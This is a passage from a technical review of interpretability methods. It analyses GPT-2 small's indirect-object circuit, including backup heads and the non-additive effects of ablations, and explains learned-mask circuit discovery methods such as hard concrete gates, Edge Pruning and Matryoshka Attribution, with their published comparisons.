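Wang and colleagues checked the roles separately. On average, the name movers placed 59% of their attention on "Mary". When the researchers passed a name directly through a name mover's weights, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated them by replacing the four heads' outputs with outputs from edited sentences. Reversing only the position signal changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while replacing only the name signal with an unrelated name lowered it to 2.45. They approximated all six combinations they tested with a sum:

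logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. The formula is within 0.45 of every measured value, so the effects of the two signals nearly add up, even though the heads that carry them interact strongly with other heads.

### How group knockouts revealed the backups

Most of the groups contain several similar heads, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers by removing the three they had found, all at once, by mean ablation. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching in the ablated model, heads that had contributed little were now the main contributors. They labelled eight of these heads backups because the heads belonged to no other group and had direct effects above 2%, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary.

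The eight heads are called "backup" heads because of how they responded to one knockout, but they don't all do the same thing. L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 behave much like name movers. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and promote both, L11H2 favours the wrong name, and L9H7 attends to the second "John".

Removing heads one at a time would not have singled out these eight backups. Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by how much ablating each one changed the model's logits, and none of the eight was in the top 20. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 60% of the time under zero ablation and 75% under mean ablation, where chance would be 50%.

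Attention patterns in the intact model are a better clue. From the final position, the backups place an average of 19% of their attention on "Mary", and other heads place 3%. Ranking heads by this attention puts a backup above one of the other heads 96% of the time. But a researcher has to know what name movers do before looking for this pattern.

The list of eight backup heads may also be incomplete. Gong and colleagues searched for backups without first removing the name movers. They looked for heads that attend to "Mary" and have weights suited to copying names, but contribute little directly. Three of the five heads they found were known backups, while the other two, L11H1 and L11H6, are not in the 26-head circuit. Removing the name movers increased the direct contribution of these five heads by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.047 for similar heads in the same layers.

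### Removing name movers and backups together

Gong and colleagues measured the joint drops with zero ablation, using one sentence template and four samples of 96 prompts. The intact model's logit difference on these prompts was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together causes a drop 1.9 times as large as the sum of the drops from removing each head alone, whereas the drops for random sets of the same size were approximately additive. If the name movers are treated as one component and the backups as another, their interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. Within each group, the joint drop is slightly smaller than the sum of the single drops, so all the excess damage comes from interaction between the groups.

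Removing all eight backups together lowers performance by 0.30 in the intact model and by 1.02 once the name movers are gone. Removing just one backup from the damaged model lowers it by 0.102 on average, which adds up to about 0.82 for all eight. The joint effect is 0.20 larger than this sum, which suggests that the backups also compensate for one another.

The backups account for only part of the compensation. Gong and colleagues calculated how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers.

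| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

Slightly more than half of the increase came from heads outside the backup group. These include the two negative name movers, which have less to suppress once the name movers are removed. The published totals don't show how much of the change came from those two heads, and some of it may come from normalisation.

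To test whether the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The response therefore accounts for 0.57 of the 1.02 lost when the backups are removed from the model without name movers, and the backups' original outputs account for the other 0.45.

The response is also gradual. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs to zero in four equal steps, and the average drop from removing one backup rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This looks more like the fixed opposing gain described earlier than a switch that turns on when the name movers fail. But these are averages over eight heads, so some of the heads could still have a threshold.

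### Removing every head costs less than removing the circuit

In the experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues described earlier, which used resample ablation on 1,000 pairs of prompts, removing the circuit caused a drop of 4.75, removing the other 118 heads caused a drop of 1.44, and removing all 144 caused a drop of 3.68. If the drops added up, the last would have been 6.19, so the interaction between the two sets is −2.52 (−2.51 from the rounded figures).

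Once the other heads are gone, removing the circuit lowers the score by only 2.24, less than half the drop when they are present. Removing the other heads lowers the score when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone.

So the other heads, as a group, aren't a backup for the circuit, because a backup would become more useful once the circuit was removed. The experiment doesn't identify which of these heads push the model towards the wrong name. In a 2024 study by Shi and colleagues, removing all of the model's edges similarly did less damage than removing only the circuit's edges.

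The drops aren't additive within the circuit either. The published single drops of its 26 heads add up to 5.66, 0.91 more than their joint drop of 4.75. The difference is modest because much larger interactions of opposite sign partly cancel. The 36 negative interactions between S-inhibition heads and earlier heads, mentioned above, total −3.49, and the eight interactions between an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover total +2.62.

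These eight are positive because the negative name movers lower the logit difference less when the S-inhibition heads are removed. Removing L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 once L8H6 is gone. Like the name movers, L10H7 probably relies on the S-inhibition heads to direct its attention, so without L8H6 it attends less to "Mary" and suppresses that name less.

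The results of the two studies cannot be combined because they used different ablation methods (zero and resample) and different prompts. Gong and colleagues used one template, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used Wang and colleagues' full prompt generator. Subtracting the 1.30 for name movers and backups from the 4.75 for the circuit, for example, would not give the value of the other 15 heads.

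### Which heads each ranking misplaces

Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored every head by activation patching in both directions on the same 1,000 pairs. For 12 of the 26 heads, the table shows the pure effect (from denoising), the interaction with the rest of the model, and the single drop (from noising), with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets.

| Head | Group | Pure effect (rank) | Interaction | Single drop (rank) |
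|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 | +0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L10H0 | Name mover | +0.821 (3) | −0.443 | +0.378 (10) |
| L10H10 | Backup | +0.481 (4) | −0.368 | +0.113 (20) |
| L10H6 | Backup | +0.309 (5) | −0.132 | +0.177 (15) |
| L10H1 | Backup | +0.257 (6) | −0.146 | +0.110 (21) |
| L9H0 | Backup | +0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
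| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | +1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.062 | +1.082 (2) |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | +0.000 (63) | +0.544 | +0.544 (5) |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 | +0.451 (7) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

L9H9 has by far the largest pure effect, but the interaction cancels almost all of it, so the head falls from rank 1 to rank 12. The four backups most like name movers fall from ranks between 4 and 12 to ranks between 15 and 128. L9H6 is the most extreme case, falling from rank 2 to rank 142 even though it copies the correct name. Removing it alone improves the model's score by 0.473, so a search that discards apparently harmful heads would discard this name mover. It would rank ninth by absolute effect size, but only because removing it appears to help.

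Denoising makes the opposite mistake. It ranks L8H6, the head with the largest single drop, 133rd. It also leaves eight of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads outside the top 26, and the exception, L5H5, ranks only 19th.

Denoising misses these heads because the counterfactual prompt contains three unrelated names. Restoring a duplicate-token head's output in that prompt brings back information about a repeated name, but the prompt has no repeated name. The prompt also contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so steering the name movers cannot make them copy either one.

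The 26 heads with the largest single drops include 19 of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the 26 with the largest pure effects include 14. Together, the two lists contain 23 of the circuit's heads. The other three, L10H7, L11H10 and L11H2, all lower the score in both directions of patching. The combined list also contains between 12 and 19 heads from outside the circuit, so a researcher would still need to test it.

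These ranks are based on average effects, and the effects vary considerably between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### A low single drop does not identify a backup

A large pure effect and a small single drop suggest that other heads can do the same job as the backup head. If those other heads are the name movers, removing them should increase the backup head's single drop. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this for all eight backup heads and for L10H7.

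| Head | Single drop, intact model | Single drop, name movers removed | Interaction with name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| L10H1 | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| L9H0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| L10H6 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| L9H7 | +0.34 | +0.36 | +0.03 |
| L11H9 | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| L10H2 | +0.05 | +0.31 | +0.26 |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.60 |
| L10H7 (negative name mover) | −1.25 | +0.27 | +1.52 |

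The first four heads behave most like name movers, but three of them show almost no interaction with the name movers. Among the backups, L11H2 changes the most, and it normally favours the wrong name. L10H7 changes even more, although Wang and colleagues didn't classify it as a backup. How closely a head's function resembles that of the name movers is therefore a poor guide to whether it will matter more after they are removed.

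Wang and colleagues may still have labelled the three heads correctly. They measured each head's direct effect with the other heads held fixed, whereas a single drop includes the reactions of later heads. A head could write more towards "Mary" after the knockout and still have a small single drop if other heads made up for its loss. One test of this explanation would be to remove the name movers and then measure the joint drop of several backups, using the same type of ablation.

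Each of the three heads has a negative interaction with the rest of the model as a whole, so some part of the model other than the name movers must also reduce the drop from ablating each one alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't identify that part. A small drop from ablating a single head could therefore mean that the head is irrelevant, that it is a backup for the name movers, or that something else offsets its effect.

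### How far the results generalise

The prompts cover a narrow range of sentences. All 15 templates mention the subject twice and the indirect object once, and the names come from a list of 100 short English first names. Wang and colleagues also tested the model on passages that repeat the indirect object, for example by inserting "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated the subject, "John", instead, the logit difference was 3.64 and the error rate was 0.4%. When "Mary" is repeated, the S-inhibition heads also attend to her second mention, which the published circuit doesn't explain. The interactions between heads could also be different on these passages.

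The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks. Removing any one block after the first had little effect, but removing all the blocks after the first made the model unable to do the task. This is a larger case of the same non-additivity, and none of the head measurements cover it.

Evidence from other models is limited. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that a few heads affect the answer directly, but not all of them attend to the two names. Gong and colleagues note that the GPT-2 small circuit is the only one with documented backups, so no one can check in another model whether a method finds the right backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret their interaction values because the heads in the GPT-2 small circuit fall into distinct functional groups, and they warn that heads may not divide so neatly in other models and tasks.

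Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads because they contributed after the name movers were removed, so some positive interaction between the two groups was almost guaranteed. The size of that interaction is informative about this circuit, but it isn't an estimate of how much redundancy a typical circuit contains.

A mixture of dependence and redundancy also appears in GPT-2 small's year-prediction task. An earlier study described the first four MLP blocks in this task mostly as a chain, which would make their interactions negative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions in four of the six pairs, but blocks 2 and 3 had a positive interaction, like the pair of blocks 1 and 2 described earlier. The signs were the same under mean and resample ablation. The mixture is therefore less likely to be peculiar to the name task, but the evidence comes from the same small model. The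 name circuit shows that single-component scores can misrank important parts of a trained transformer, but one circuit is not enough to tell how often this happens in others.

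## How learned masks choose components together

A one-shot ranking measures every component against the same background, usually the intact model. With a learned mask, the background changes as training adjusts the weights of all the components together:

1. Freeze the model and give each component a mask weight m between 0 and 1.
2. Run the model on a prompt, replacing each component's output with the blend m × a + (1 − m) × a′. Here a is the output that the component computes in this run and a′ is its replacement value.
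3. Compute a loss that rises as the behaviour weakens or departs from the full model's.
4. Add a cost that rises with the size of the circuit.
5. Adjust all the weights by gradient descent, and repeat from step 2 with new prompts.
6. Round the weights: keep components above a threshold such as 0.5 and ablate the rest.

A mask weight of 1 leaves a component unchanged, and a weight of 0 ablates it completely. One backward pass gives the gradient for every mask weight, so a training step needs no more passes for 32,491 edges than for 144 heads. Training usually takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

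The loss determines what the circuit has to reproduce. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use the KL divergence from the full model's output, which avoids rewarding circuits for leaving out harmful components. But a circuit can still match the full model without including them. In the six-component model, a circuit of A, C and D scores 8, the same as the intact model, because the effects of E and F cancel.

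### The gradient as an average marginal effect

Learned masks are easiest to analyse when every component is fully on or fully off. Suppose that each training step includes component i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and that training adjusts these probabilities. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, set up the problem this way for shrinking networks. As before, let V(K) be the score of circuit K minus the score of the fully ablated model, and let λ be the cost of including one component. Training then tries to maximise:

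J = E[V(K)] − λ Σ pᵢ

To find the gradient for one component k, split the expected score according to whether k is in the circuit:

E[V(K)] = pₖ × E[V(K ∪ {k})] + (1 − pₖ) × E[V(K∖{k})]

Neither expectation on the right depends on pₖ, because the other components are on or off independently of k. The derivative is therefore their difference, less the cost:

∂J/∂pₖ = E[V(K ∪ {k}) − V(K∖{k})] − λ

The expectation in this formula is the average marginal effect of k over circuits sampled from the current mask. Li and Janson derive the same result for edges. The average marginal effect equals the single-component drop if every other component is certain to be on, and the gain from restoring k alone if every other component is certain to be off. Forward search measures that gain in its first step. Between these extremes, k's gradient depends on which other components are likely to be present, so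 training chooses the components jointly.

The interactions defined earlier show what this adds to a ranking:

average marginal effect of k = D(k) + Σ I(T ∪ {k}) × Π (1 − pⱼ)

The sum runs over all non-empty sets T of other components, and the product over the members j of T. Each interaction is weighted by the probability that all the other components in it are absent. A ranking by single drops uses only D(k), whereas mask training responds to interactions of every order without measuring any of them separately.

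J is also linear in each pₖ when the other probabilities are fixed, so changing a fractional probability to either 0 or 1, whichever gives the higher J, never lowers J. Some on-off mask is therefore at least as good as any fractional one.

### Training a mask on the six components

For the six-component model, the expected score is:

4(pA + pB − pA pB) + 4 pC pD − pE + pF

A cost of 2 per component gives the following gradients.

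| Component | Gradient of J | Value with everything included |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4(1 − pB) − 2 | −2 |
| B | 4(1 − pA) − 2 | −2 |
| C | 4pD − 2 | +2 |
| D | 4pC − 2 | +2 |
| E | −3 | −3 |
| F | −1 | −1 |

The probabilities of keeping E and F always fall, since E does harm and F adds less than the penalty for keeping it. C and D each make the other worth keeping as long as both are likely to be present. The probabilities for A and B both start to fall, because each adds nothing while the other is certain to be present. As pB falls, however, A becomes more valuable, and its gradient turns positive once pB is below 0.5.

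The next table shows the steps of simple gradient ascent. Each step adds 0.05 times the gradient to each probability and clips the result to between 0 and 1. B starts at 0.99 and the others start at 1.

| Step | A | B | C and D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
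| 26 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training keeps A, C and D, a set that the ranking by single drops missed and one of the two best sets of three. The more thorough backward search also found a best set, but mask training is still practical with thousands of edges.

A and B first approach 0.5 together and then separate. At exactly 0.5 each, both gradients are zero, but this balance is unstable. If pB is slightly lower, A's gradient is positive and B's is negative, which widens the gap. In this example, the gap grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step, so a difference of 0.0001 would reach about 0.9 after 50 steps. The two components have identical effects, so which one the mask keeps depends on random variation in training. The finished mask does not show that the other would have worked equally well.

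Whether training keeps C and D depends on where they start. With a penalty of 2 per component, if both start at 0.4, their gradients are −0.4 and training removes both. This does not lower J, because A alone (4 − 2) and A, C and D together (8 − 6) both give a net value of 2. With a penalty of 1.5, C and D survive from equal starting values only if they start above 0.375. If they start lower, training ends with A or B alone and a net value of 2.5, although adding C and D would give 3.5.

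Starting with everything included can cause the opposite error. With a penalty of 3 per component, J is 1 for A alone and −1 for A, C and D together. Training that starts from the full model keeps C and D, because removing either one alone loses 4 points and reduces the penalty by only 3. Only removing both at once would improve J. Gradient descent can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change helps but a larger one would.

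### Making the choice differentiable

The gradient formula averages over every possible circuit, so researchers can only estimate the gradient from samples. Li and Janson found that drawing on-off masks and comparing the losses with and without each component gave poor estimates, because most of the variation came from which other edges the mask included. Practical methods therefore use the derivative of the loss with respect to the mask weight, which requires letting the weight take values between 0 and 1.

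Training the blending weights directly, with a penalty proportional to their sum, can leave them at fractional values that work well as multipliers, so it remains unclear which components to keep.

#### The hard concrete gate

Louizos and colleagues developed a random gate that is often exactly 0 or 1 but can also take values in between. With u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ):

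s = sigmoid([log u − log(1 − u) + log α] / β)

m = min(1, max(0, s(ζ − γ) + γ))

Training adjusts log α, which determines how likely the gate is to be open. The temperature β controls how strongly the values of s cluster near 0 and 1. With the usual settings of γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, the second line stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1.

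The size cost is λ times the expected number of gates that aren't zero:

expected size = Σ sigmoid(log αᵢ − β log(−γ/ζ))

For example, with β = 0.5 and log α = 0, the gate is exactly 0 on 23% of draws, exactly 1 on another 23% and fractional on the remaining 54%, so it counts as 0.77 of a component. Raising log α to 3 makes the gate exactly 1 on 86% of draws, and it then counts as 0.985 of a component.

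The penalty depends on the probability that a gate is open at all, not on its value, so shrinking an open gate from 1 to 0.3 does not by itself lower the penalty. No gradient passes through a clipped value, but the noise sometimes puts even a usually closed gate between 0 and 1, where training can reopen it.

After training, researchers drop the noise and set each mask value to min(1, max(0, sigmoid(log α)(ζ − γ) + γ)). This value can still be fractional, so for circuit discovery they finally round it to 0 or 1.

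#### The straight-through estimator

A straight-through estimator uses a strictly on-off mask in the forward pass and an invented derivative in the backward pass. For a trainable parameter l:

forward: m = 1 if l > 0, and 0 otherwise

backward: treat ∂m/∂l as 1, or as the derivative of sigmoid(l)

The derivative of the step function is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent could not use it to learn the mask. Louizos and colleagues object that replacing this derivative makes the gradients biased.

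Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) show in *Matryoshka Attribution* that when the backward pass uses a derivative of 1, each component's gradient is the attribution-patching estimate computed in the currently masked model. The method therefore updates the background after each change, but it is still biased because it estimates the effect of a complete removal from a local slope. That slope can greatly understate the drop, as in the earlier example of a nearly saturated attention head.

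#### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson reduce this error in uniform gradient sampling by measuring slopes at random points between 0 and 1. The effect of switching a component on equals the integral of the slope over the whole interval:

V(m = 1) − V(m = 0) = ∫₀¹ (∂V/∂m) dm

A slope measured at a uniformly random m therefore equals the full effect on average. Doing this for one component at a time would be too slow, so the method does it for many edges in the same run. An edge with inclusion probability θ gets:

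- a random value between 0 and 1, with probability w = θ(1 − θ)
- the value 1, with probability θ − w/2
- the value 0, with probability 1 − θ − w/2

An edge's gradient comes only from the runs in which the edge has a random value. These make up a quarter of the runs at θ = 0.5 and about 5% at θ = 0.95, so the mask becomes almost entirely on-off as training settles.

The estimate would be exact if the other edges were all on or off. Li and Janson assume that having many fractional edges at once introduces little bias, which is a strong assumption early in training. Every edge starts at θ ≈ 0.73, so about a fifth of them (about 6,400 in GPT-2 small) are fractional in a typical run.

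They use the same starting value for every edge because random starting values led to worse circuits. In the six-component example with a penalty of 2, starting every component at 0.73 also works. It gives C and D a gradient of +0.92, so both survive.

### What successive methods changed

Voita and colleagues (2019) put hard concrete gates on the attention heads of a translation model and trained the model's weights along with the gates, so the remaining heads could adapt as others were removed. This is useful for making a model smaller, but the heads that remain may not be the ones the original model relied on.

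Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced subnetwork probing in 2021. It kept the pretrained weights fixed and put a gate on each one, so training could only select from what the model already contained. Conmy and colleagues later applied the gates to whole components. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) masks weights and edges together, and trains the masks to reproduce the full model's predicted label on each input.

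#### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues moved the gates to edges. In Edge Pruning, component i receives this sum from the components before it:

input to i = Σ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ]

Here yⱼ is component j's output in the current run, ỹⱼ is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and zⱼᵢ is the weight of the edge from j to i. The same output can now reach one component intact and another in ablated form.

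Edge Pruning gives each receiving component its own blend of earlier outputs, so it has to store every output separately instead of keeping only the residual stream's running total. This takes much more memory, and Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 graphics processors for a 13-billion-parameter model.

They also replaced the fixed cost per edge with a target. If s is the share of edges removed so far and t is the target share, the loss includes:

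λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Gradient descent adjusts the mask to reduce the total loss, while gradient ascent adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to increase this term. While too few edges have been removed, λ₁ keeps rising, which increases the penalty for each remaining edge. The target rises steadily from 0 during training. Because training tends to stop slightly short of the target, Bhaskar and colleagues recommend a final value above 1, even though no circuit can reach it.

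Training had difficulty removing enough edges with edge weights alone, so the method also uses a weight for each component, multiplied by the weights of the component's outgoing edges. Lowering that one weight removes all those edges together, so training can discard unimportant components quickly. After training, the edges whose products are above a threshold form the circuit.

#### Training the replacement value

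Li and Janson also trained the replacement for an ablated component's output. Their method, optimal ablation, uses a constant chosen to keep the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the full model's. The constant carries no information about the prompt, but it avoids much of the damage that a misleading replacement can do.

The best constant to substitute for an ablated edge's value depends on which other edges are ablated. ACDC would have to retrain the constants for every candidate circuit, but mask training can train them together with the mask. Li and Janson allow only one constant per component, shared by all its ablated edges. A separate constant for every edge would add many more trainable parameters and might let the ablated model compute things that the original could not.

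Their size penalty also counts an edge up to 50% more heavily if the components it connects have few other edges in the circuit, which favours circuits with fewer components.

#### Step-function masks

Gao and colleagues used strictly on-off masks in a 2025 study of transformers trained to have mostly zero weights. A step function set each small unit to on or off, and the backward pass used a smooth substitute for the step's derivative. Training therefore tested only circuits that could exist after rounding, but the gradients were approximate.

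### One ordering for every size

A mask trained with one size penalty or target gives one circuit, so researchers have to train a new mask for each size to plot faithfulness against size. Arora and colleagues avoid this by training a single ordering of the components to use at all sizes. In their method, Matryoshka Attribution, each circuit contains all the smaller ones, like Russian nesting dolls.

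Each of the n components has a score sᵢ, which starts at 0. A training step then works as follows:

1. Draw a budget k at random from 1 to n − 1.
2. Find the number c for which Σ sigmoid(sᵢ + c) = k, by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.
3. Give each component the mask weight mᵢ = sigmoid(sᵢ + c) and run the blended model.
4. Adjust the scores to improve the model's performance on the task.

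This formula for the weights is the sigmoid top-k mask. For example, three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2 get weights of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 with a budget of 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 with a budget of 2. Raising the budget raises every weight but never changes their order. The budget fixes the total weight, so the loss needs no separate penalty for size. After training, researchers sort the components by score and keep the top k for whatever k they want.

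Let gᵢ be the rate at which the task score rises with mᵢ in the blended run. With learning rate η, ordinary gradient training changes the component's score by:

Δsᵢ = η mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)(gᵢ − ḡ)

Here ḡ is the average of all the rates, weighted by mⱼ(1 − mⱼ). Weights near 0.5, close to the boundary of the circuit, change the most. A component's weight rises only if its rate is above this average, which replaces the fixed penalty λ.

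#### How one step recovers integrated gradients

Arora and colleagues prove that the first training step gives a version of integrated gradients, the method behind EAP-IG. All scores start at 0, so every component has the same weight, which must be t = k/n for the weights to sum to k. Every component is therefore the same fraction t of the way from its counterfactual value to its original computation, and mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) equals t(1 − t) for every component.

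The budget is random, so t is roughly uniform between 0 and 1. Averaging the first update over all budgets gives:

E[Δsᵢ] ≈ η ∫₀¹ t(1 − t) [gᵢ(t) − ḡ(t)] dt = (η/6) (IGᵢ − average IG)

IGᵢ is the weighted average of gᵢ(t) along the path from the fully ablated model to the intact one, with weights 6t(1 − t). The factor of 6 makes the weights integrate to 1. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

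One step equals integrated gradients only on average, because it uses a single random budget. Even then, the weights emphasise the middle of the path, whereas standard integrated gradients treats all of it equally. Subtracting the average leaves the ranking unchanged. The path also blends each component's output, while EAP-IG blends the two prompts' embeddings.

If each component's strength varies as before, the weighted averages in the six-component model are 2 for each of A, B, C and D, 1 for F and −1 for E. (The earlier five-point averages differed because their points lay closer to the original prompt.) Subtracting the overall average of 1.33 leaves A, B, C and D tied at +0.67, with F at −0.33 and E at −2.33. One step is therefore enough to put E and F last, but not to show that only one of A and B belongs in a set of three. Only later steps, when the scores are no longer equal, can depend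 on which components are ahead.

The proof also assumes plain gradient descent. The Adam optimiser, which is more common, divides each update by the typical size of that component's gradient plus a small constant ε. When ε is tiny, the first step depends on the sign of each centred effect but not its size. Arora and colleagues show that a large ε restores the link to integrated gradients.

#### Why no ordering is best at every size

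Nested circuits cannot always be optimal at every size. In the six-component model, the best pair is A and F (or B and F), but neither of the best triples includes F. The table compares two orderings with the best possible score at each size.

| Size | Best possible | Order A, F, C, D, B, E | Order A, C, D, F, B, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
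| 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The second ordering is better on average, because it loses 1 point at size 2 while the first loses 3 points at size 3. A researcher who cared more than three times as much about pairs as about triples would do better with the first. The best ordering therefore depends on how often training draws each budget. Arora and colleagues found that drawing small budgets more often tended to improve small circuits but worsen performance averaged over all sizes.

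The same limit applies to every ranking, but masks trained separately for each circuit size can avoid it. Arora and colleagues measured how close such masks came to being nested anyway, using two older kinds of mask on 12 combinations of task and model. On average, the larger circuit contained 97% of the smaller circuit's components for one kind and 90% for the other. The lowest average for any combination was 80%.

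This suggests that nesting does little harm when the components are whole heads and MLP blocks. But the test covers only the circuits that training found, which may not be the best ones. If training reaches the same local optimum at every size, the circuits it finds will be nested even when the best circuits are not.

### Rounding, tuning and overfitting

Mask training can succeed on blended models and still produce a poor circuit. In the six-component model, A and B together contribute 4 × min(1, a + b) points, so they supply the full 4 when each is at half strength. If each is instead fully on with probability 0.5, independently of the other, their expected contribution is 3, because both are absent a quarter of the time.

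If the penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights, two components at half strength also incur the same penalty as one at full strength, so the penalty doesn't push training to keep just one. Rounding then treats both components alike. Keeping only weights above 0.5 removes both and loses 4 points, while keeping weights of at least 0.5 retains both, though the second adds nothing. The hard concrete gate discourages such splits because its penalty applies to each open gate.

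Another remedy is to make the mask sharper during training. One of the older masks that Arora and colleagues tested sets m = sigmoid(s/τ) and lowers τ from 50 to 0.1. A component with a score of 1 has a weight of 0.505 at the start and 0.99995 at the end. By then the model is close to the rounded circuit, but the gradients for components with weights near 0 or 1 have almost vanished, so training can hardly correct a mistake.

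Matryoshka Attribution also has a rounding gap. With a budget of 3 and six equal scores, it trains on all six components at half strength rather than on a circuit of three. Arora and colleagues also tried on-off masks in the forward pass. For whole heads and MLP blocks, the smooth version worked best overall. Some of the on-off versions ordered the components badly wrong on the name task in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. Changing only how they sampled the budgets could determine whether a version failed this way or gave a normal result.

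Such sensitivity is a practical disadvantage compared with rankings. Adam's usual ε of 10⁻⁸ worked well enough for heads and MLP blocks. For individual neurons it worked worse than plain gradient descent, so Arora and colleagues had to raise it to 10⁻². Mask methods that penalize circuit size need further tuning, because the penalty that gives a circuit of the desired size differs between tasks.

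Repeating the training shows how much chance matters, but researchers have mostly reported whether performance was stable. Bhaskar and colleagues found that Edge Pruning gave very similar sparsity and faithfulness when it started from different random masks. Arora and colleagues trained their method with three random seeds on the same 12 combinations of model and task, and the standard deviation of the CPR was below 0.2 on 11 of them. On the other, a set of hard science questions in Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation was 0.43 and the mean was 2.50.

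Repeated training runs can perform equally well but find different components. In the six-component model, replacing A with B changes neither the size nor the score of a circuit. To detect this redundancy, researchers would have to compare the components of circuits from repeated runs. Even then, they could miss B if every run selected A, perhaps because A's effect is slightly different.

A mask can also overfit because it has so many adjustable weights. With one weight for each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, a training set of 200 prompts leaves about 160 weights per prompt. Training can then keep edges that help only on those prompts, or drop edges that the prompts rarely use. Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier work tested circuits on the same examples used to find them, and they used separate prompts for training, validation and testing. Testing on new prompts from the same templates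 can show that a mask has memorised its training examples, but a mask that passes this test can still depend on features that all the templates share.

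## Measured comparisons of rankings and learned masks

Learned masks have beaten rankings in most published comparisons, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on how researchers score the circuits. In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues reported that Edge Pruning found circuits in GPT-2 small with less than half the edges that earlier methods such as ACDC and EAP needed for the same faithfulness. Li and Janson reported a similar advantage for uniform gradient sampling. Both studies judged the circuits at least partly by KL divergence from the full model's output, the same quantity they had trained the masks to minimize.

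### Smaller circuits at unequal accuracy

In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) trained hard concrete gates at several levels at once, from whole attention and MLP blocks down to single neurons. They compared their method in GPT-2 with EAP, Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, which masks weights and edges together. The table gives their results on the indirect-object task.

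| Method | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | KL divergence from full model | Logit difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 19% | 0% | 2.447 | −0.18 | 0% |
| Edge Pruning | 43% | 0% | 0.169 | 3.62 | 95.2% |
| DiscoGP | 59% | 0% | 6.687 | 8.75 | 93.1% |
| Multi-granular masks | 76% | 50% | 0.466 | 5.01 | 95.8% |

The multi-granular circuit is the smallest by these counts, but its KL divergence is almost three times Edge Pruning's. On a task about gendered pronouns, the multi-granular method removes only slightly more heads than Edge Pruning (78% against 72%) but has almost five times the divergence. The best evidence for the new method is from the year task, where it removes 94% of the heads, compared with 75% for Edge Pruning and 22% for EAP, and its divergence of 0.048 is close to Edge Pruning's 0.044.

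Counting heads and MLP blocks also puts the edge methods at a disadvantage. An edge method removes a head only if it removes every edge connected to that head, and neither EAP nor Edge Pruning is designed to remove neurons.

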